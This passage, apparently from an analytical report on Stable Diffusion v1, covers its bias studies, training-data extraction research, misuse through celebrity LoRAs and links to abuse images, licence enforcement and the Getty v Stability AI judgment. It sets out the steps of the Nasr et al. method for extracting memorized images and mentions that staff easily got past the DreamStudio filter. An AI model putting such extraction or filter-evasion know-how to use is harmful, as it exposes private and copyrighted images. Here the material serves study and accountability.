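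The card's bias paragraph doesn't mention gender, or a bias that Schramowski and colleagues found when they gave v1.4 short prompts combining a country's name with the word "body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries. More than 75 percent of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 percent. The training data had the same bias. Of the images closest to the Japanese version of the phrase, 90 percent were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent.

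The card's explanation is that the data underrepresented communities using other languages, but this doesn't fit the bias very well. The data did include images of Japanese people. The problem was that so many of them were pornographic, and more images from the same sources might have made the bias worse.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not solve the problem. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 2,000 images with each of four versions, using the same 20 occupations and five gender-neutral prompts. The oldest version was v1.5, which is closely related to v1.4. An automatic classifier gave the following results.

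| Version | Images labeled male | Images labeled white |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% |

Gupta and Brown counted women as the historical majority in half of the occupations, including nursing and teaching, but 57.6 percent of the images for those occupations showed men. Women make up 48 percent of American scientists but between 1 and 18 percent of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. The racial figures show a slight trend toward white faces, but Gupta and Brown did not compare them with the workforce, so the figures do not show how far the models are from reality.

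*BiasIG* (2026) compared eight models and found that the newer ones, including SDXL, were fairly balanced by sex but poor on racial diversity. Gupta and Brown, however, found that SDXL produced the most male-skewed images of the four models they tested, which suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and scoring. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found systematic gender and ethnic biases in pictures of occupations from five models, including Midjourney v6.1, DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

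Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. It produced 68.5 percent men, compared with 84.5 percent for the Stable Diffusion versions on the same occupations. They made only 100 images with it, so this is only weak evidence that commercial models may be less skewed.

### Memorization

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested whether v1.4 memorized duplicated images, as Esser had admitted. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the 160 million training images, then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all.

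Nobody could compare so many images with the whole training set, so they looked first for images that resembled one another. Because the starting noise differs each time, the model normally gives a different picture. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures for one caption were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized something. Nasr and colleagues then compared the likely cases with the training images and found 94 copies by a strict numerical measure of the difference between pixels. Checking by eye brought the total to 109. (They describe the additional copies as "a further 13", which would make 107.)

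That is about one memorized image for every 3,200 captions, even though the search focused on the images the model was most likely to have memorized. A test of 10,000 unusual training images found no copies. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Esser was therefore right about the cause, and the developers could have reduced the problem by removing duplicates before training.

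Although the rate is low, the copies can raise privacy and copyright problems, and some raise both. In 58 percent of them, the main subject was a recognizable person. Of all the copies, 35 percent carried an explicit copyright notice that did not allow free use, and another 61 percent had no notice but may have been protected through the website that hosted them.

A user can also generate a copy by accident. In one case, Nasr and colleagues entered only the name of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, and the model returned a nearly exact copy of the photograph from her Wikipedia profile. The photograph's license allows reuse but requires credit. The generated copy included none, so sharing it would have broken the misuse section's rule on licensed material. The low average rate doesn't protect the photographer or the person in the picture, because the model can reproduce a memorized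 image every time someone enters the right words.

The count is also conservative, since it includes only near-copies. A new but recognizable picture of Barack Obama doesn't count as memorized, although a similar picture of a private person could still invade their privacy. The count doesn't settle whether the model "contains" its training images. Nasr and colleagues left that question open, and it later reached the courts.

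The card's warning of "some degree of memorization" was fair, but it did not indicate how many images would be copied or that most would show real people. Nor did the card compare Stable Diffusion with other models. Nasr and colleagues judged Google's unreleased Imagen to be worse. They extracted 23 images using its 1,000 most duplicated captions, but this is hard to compare with the search of 350,000 captions for Stable Diffusion. The better evidence is that Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

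Removing duplicates was only a partial remedy. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of research on the safety of these models, supports the link between duplication and successful extraction. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0, and found that models with de-duplicated training data still produced some copies. In these copies, which Webster called "template verbatims", the model reproduces most of a training image but changes part of it. They are harder to detect because a program has to ignore the changed part to recognize the rest as a copy.

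## Misuse, enforcement and the withdrawal of training data, 2022 to 2026

On 8 August 2022, two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face worried in a group chat with Stability AI's staff that someone might take the open model without its safeguards, generate "horrible things" and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He reasoned that the makers of a purely academic model could then point to its card, which acknowledged the biases and advised against production use. At least one person close to the release therefore saw the card as something to cite after a scandal, a more modest purpose than preventing one. But Stability AI was already using the same name for its commercial service, so Passos suggested releasing the academic version under a different one. The developers kept the name. The exchange became public in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI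 Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment in a lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images.

### The reception in 2022

In Stability AI's announcement of 10 August, the engineer Passos publicly expressed excitement that such models "are being built openly". By mid-October, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times, according to company figures reported by TechCrunch and cited in the judgment.

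The weights leaked before the release, and journalists reported that people were already using the model to make sexual images of real people. In September 2022, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, urged the White House to act on the release of such models and suggested export controls. Controls might have affected later models, but the v1 weights were already on computers around the world, under a license that let anyone republish them.

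Stability AI replied that users are responsible for what they make, and that openness lets outsiders inspect the model. Its terms of service for DreamStudio already made users "solely responsible" for their prompts, their images and the consequences of sharing them. Those terms incorporated the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license and added a ban on anything a reasonable person could find obscene, offensive or pornographic. The company therefore prohibited legal pornography on its own website, although the license allows it.

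The argument about inspection has some force, because access to the weights and code let Rando and colleagues take the safety checker apart and Nasr and colleagues search for memorized images. But neither group could repair the copies that other people had already downloaded. Stability AI could at least try to fix problems on its own servers. In April 2024 a professor warned the company that its filter was easy to get around, and an employee wrote that two colleagues had produced sexual images in DreamStudio "in like two seconds". This concerned SDXL, a later model, and the staff went on to discuss fixes. For downloaded weights, Hany Farid, a technical expert in the Getty case, called prompt filtering "nearly impossible to enforce in open source software".

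### Child abuse images among the training links

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel compared the linked images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which child protection organizations keep in databases. Some of these fingerprints match only identical files, and others still match after small changes. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find candidates that were not yet in any database, and outside organizations verified them.

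The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. That is about one suspected entry per 1.8 million in an index of 5.85 billion links. The true number was probably higher, because the search could not check images that had disappeared from the web. Even at this low rate, anyone who held a full copy could be at legal risk, because possessing a single such image is a crime in many countries. Thiel told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the whole dataset "absolutely" had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to keep it out.

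LAION took its datasets offline out of what it called "an abundance of caution". 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had already acknowledged that their scraping might pick up such images.

The v1 cards say only that LAION-5B "contains adult material". That was true, but most readers would take it to mean legal pornography. Rombach and Esser may not have known about the abuse images, and Thiel's report came 16 months after their card. They could still have written that nobody had checked the data for illegal images. The experts on both sides of the Getty case knew of no public record of anyone filtering sexual or violent images out of the v1 training data.

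The images' effect on the model is harder to establish. Thiel's total covers the whole index, but the developers trained v1 on subsets of it, so the total doesn't show how many abuse images went into v1. A model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, without having been trained on an abuse image. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, the Stanford paper acknowledges this but concludes that the images probably had some influence. The paper raises greater concern about repeated copies of one image, which reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. The memorization tests give some support to this concern, since the images that v1.4 copied were mostly heavily duplicated ones.

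By then, Stability AI had changed its own disclosures twice. The November 2022 card for Stable Diffusion 2.0 describes LAION-5B as containing "adult, violent and sexual content" and states that the developers filtered it with LAION's detector for such images. LAION put the detector's accuracy at 96 percent. Both the description and the data were clearly better than v1's. The cards for SDXL, released in 2023, no longer disclosed how the developers had trained the model or whether the data contained sexual images.

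LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed, after working with Stanford and with anti-abuse organizations in Canada and the United Kingdom. The cleaned dataset helps people who train new models, but it does not change v1, which had already been trained. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

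### The download pages

Thiel had been asking for a withdrawal since the first report. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," Thiel told Fortune (2023) about the older Stable Diffusion, especially versions without safeguards that people often used to make abusive images. The main concern was v1.5, released by Runway in October 2022, which Stanford called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes v1.5 as "particularly implicated" in the production of child abuse images.

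Runway removed v1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before the news of the cleaned dataset. It called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained, and did not mention abuse. The timing suggests a connection, but Runway never confirmed one. The removal was mainly a nuisance for programmers whose software downloaded the model from that address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised them to "Use other instead of this."

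Many people evidently kept downloading v1.5 after Runway closed its page. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which used data collected up to December 2024, put downloads of the base model on Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. These must have come from pages that other people had set up. The license allowed them to share copies, so Runway could not recall the model by closing its own page.

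Unlike Runway, CompVis did not take down its download page for v1.1, which was still up in June 2026. That month, v1.1 had a small fraction of v1.5's downloads. The developers trained v1.1 to v1.4 on the same index and gave them no stronger protection, so these checkpoints could presumably produce the same kinds of images. But the reports of actual abuse that name a version mostly name the more popular v1.5.

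### Models built to depict particular people

Abusers of an open model can train it further on photographs of one person until it reliably reproduces that person's face. Most now do this with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts the model's behavior and leaves the original weights unchanged. A LoRA takes little computing power to train and is easy to share.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 such files tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that opened in November 2022. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted individual women. The tag also covered people known only from Instagram, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers. The files came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them.

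The tag doesn't identify the underlying model, so Hawkins and colleagues also labeled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They compared Stable Diffusion with Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, which Rombach and Esser helped found.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
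| Share of these that depict women | 95% | 97% |
| Their downloads on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux had nearly caught up in downloads after only about four months. Better models seem to have made this kind of misuse more attractive, which suggests that withdrawing the older ones would now have a limited effect.

These figures count files, and nobody knows how many images users made with them or how many of those were sexual. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. Some uploaders hinted at sexual use. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" files also had the tag "sexy", and one description said the training pictures had been explicit. The count excludes files shared privately. The study also did not separate the versions of Stable Diffusion, so it traces no harm to v1.1 through v1.4. Most of the Stable Diffusion files were probably based on v1.5 and SDXL,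 given the popularity of those versions.

Nearly all of these files are for misuse by the cards' standard, because they exist to depict real people and the study found no sign that anyone had consented. The license has no item on impersonation, so a file that produces ordinary portraits of an actress may not violate it.

The hosting site Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of identifiable people there. Civitai, another hosting site, banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban the models that make them. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with modest sample images and leave users to generate sexual ones. Civitai offered to remove a person's likeness on request, but this left victims to discover the model and report it themselves.

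Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic pictures of minors. The site could therefore enforce a rule when it chose to, but it had not made the same effort to protect adult women.

### Enforcement of the license

No licensor is publicly known to have enforced CreativeML OpenRAIL-M against anyone as of December 2026. The drafters had justified the use restrictions as something a licensor could act on, so the lack of known enforcement seriously weakens their argument. Licensors may have sent warning letters or reached settlements privately, but these would not deter anyone else.

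The lack of known enforcement is not surprising. The copyright notice names "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", a group of researchers with no legal department and little to gain from suing strangers. Violators may be anonymous and have no money, and an image may not show which model made it. The thousands of modified models on Civitai were easier targets, because they were public and anyone who distributes a derivative has to pass on the use restrictions. A licensor could have checked whether uploaders included the required terms, but none is known to have done so.

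Stability AI released its next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, under a near-identical license, CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M, which named the company as a copyright owner. A company with lawyers now had the right to enforce the restrictions, but it isn't known to have done so either. With Stable Diffusion 3, in 2024, Stability AI moved to its own community license, which requires larger businesses to pay. This gives the company a commercial reason to look for violators, though not necessarily those who harm people.

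### Getty Images v Stability AI

The legal challenge that did reach a judgment was Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, filed in London in January 2023. It was not based on the license. Getty alleged that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs for training. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped much of its case. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped the claim about copies in the output after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the remaining claims on 4 November 2025.

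Stability AI's liability for v1 depended largely on who had published the weights. Getty argued that Stability AI had, since it paid for the computing, planned the launch and spoke of "our" model in emails. The judge found that CompVis had published them. The download pages belonged to CompVis, the license named Rombach and Esser, and Stability AI had only linked to the pages. Assisting with development does not create direct liability under English law, and Getty had expressly chosen not to argue that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis. Stability AI was therefore not liable for the v1 weights downloaded from those pages. It could be liable only for v1 as offered through its own services, DreamStudio and its API.

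Getty won a small victory when the judge held that some v1 images infringed its trade marks because they contained recognizable copies of the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand. She relied on two example images and called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". One of the two came from v1.2, although the developers had filtered that checkpoint's training data for watermarks. Removing duplicate images would not have been enough to prevent the copying either, because a model can learn a watermark from many different photographs.

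This is one of the few harms traced to a particular v1 checkpoint, and it tested Stability AI's position that users are responsible. The court rejected the argument that users alone are responsible, as the law firm Orrick explains in its summary, *Pixels at Dawn* (2025). Getty Images announced that responsibility for such trade marks "lies with the model provider". For v1, this is true only where the provider also ran the service.

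In Getty's experiments, v1.2, v1.4 and v2.1 also returned some pictures of a well-known singer partly undressed, although the prompts asked for news photographs of her at an awards show and included nothing sexual. This is consistent with Esser's warning about viewer discretion "irrespective of the input". The judge dismissed Getty's claim for damage to its reputation because she had no evidence that ordinary users had received such pictures with a Getty watermark. She also found no evidence that anyone had used deepfakes from the models to spread misinformation, but she was considering only what Getty had presented in a trade mark case, so her finding gives little indication of how common deepfakes were.

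The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, which would make it unlawful to import. The judge held that it was not, because it does not store or reproduce them. Tests had extracted training images from v1.4, but Getty had not argued that the model stored copies, and the experts on both sides agreed that it memorizes some images. The judge therefore did not have to decide how the law treats a memorized photograph.

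In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a short High Court of Justice ruling from December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which no court had considered before, and refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. She also remarked that all the relevant models "have now been retired". This fairly described Stability AI's services, but anyone could still download v1.1 from CompVis half a year later.

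The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even a complete win for Getty might not affect v1, because Getty accepted at trial that its claim could not succeed for v1.1 to v1.4 unless Stability AI was responsible for releasing them.

### The European ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones, a use that the model cards left unclear. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It protects the person in the picture, whereas the cards' item on sexual content protects only the viewer. Regulators can punish those who break the ban, while a model card has no means of enforcement. The ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people, but it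 is much less clear what it can do about a general-purpose model from 2022 that people already have on their own computers.
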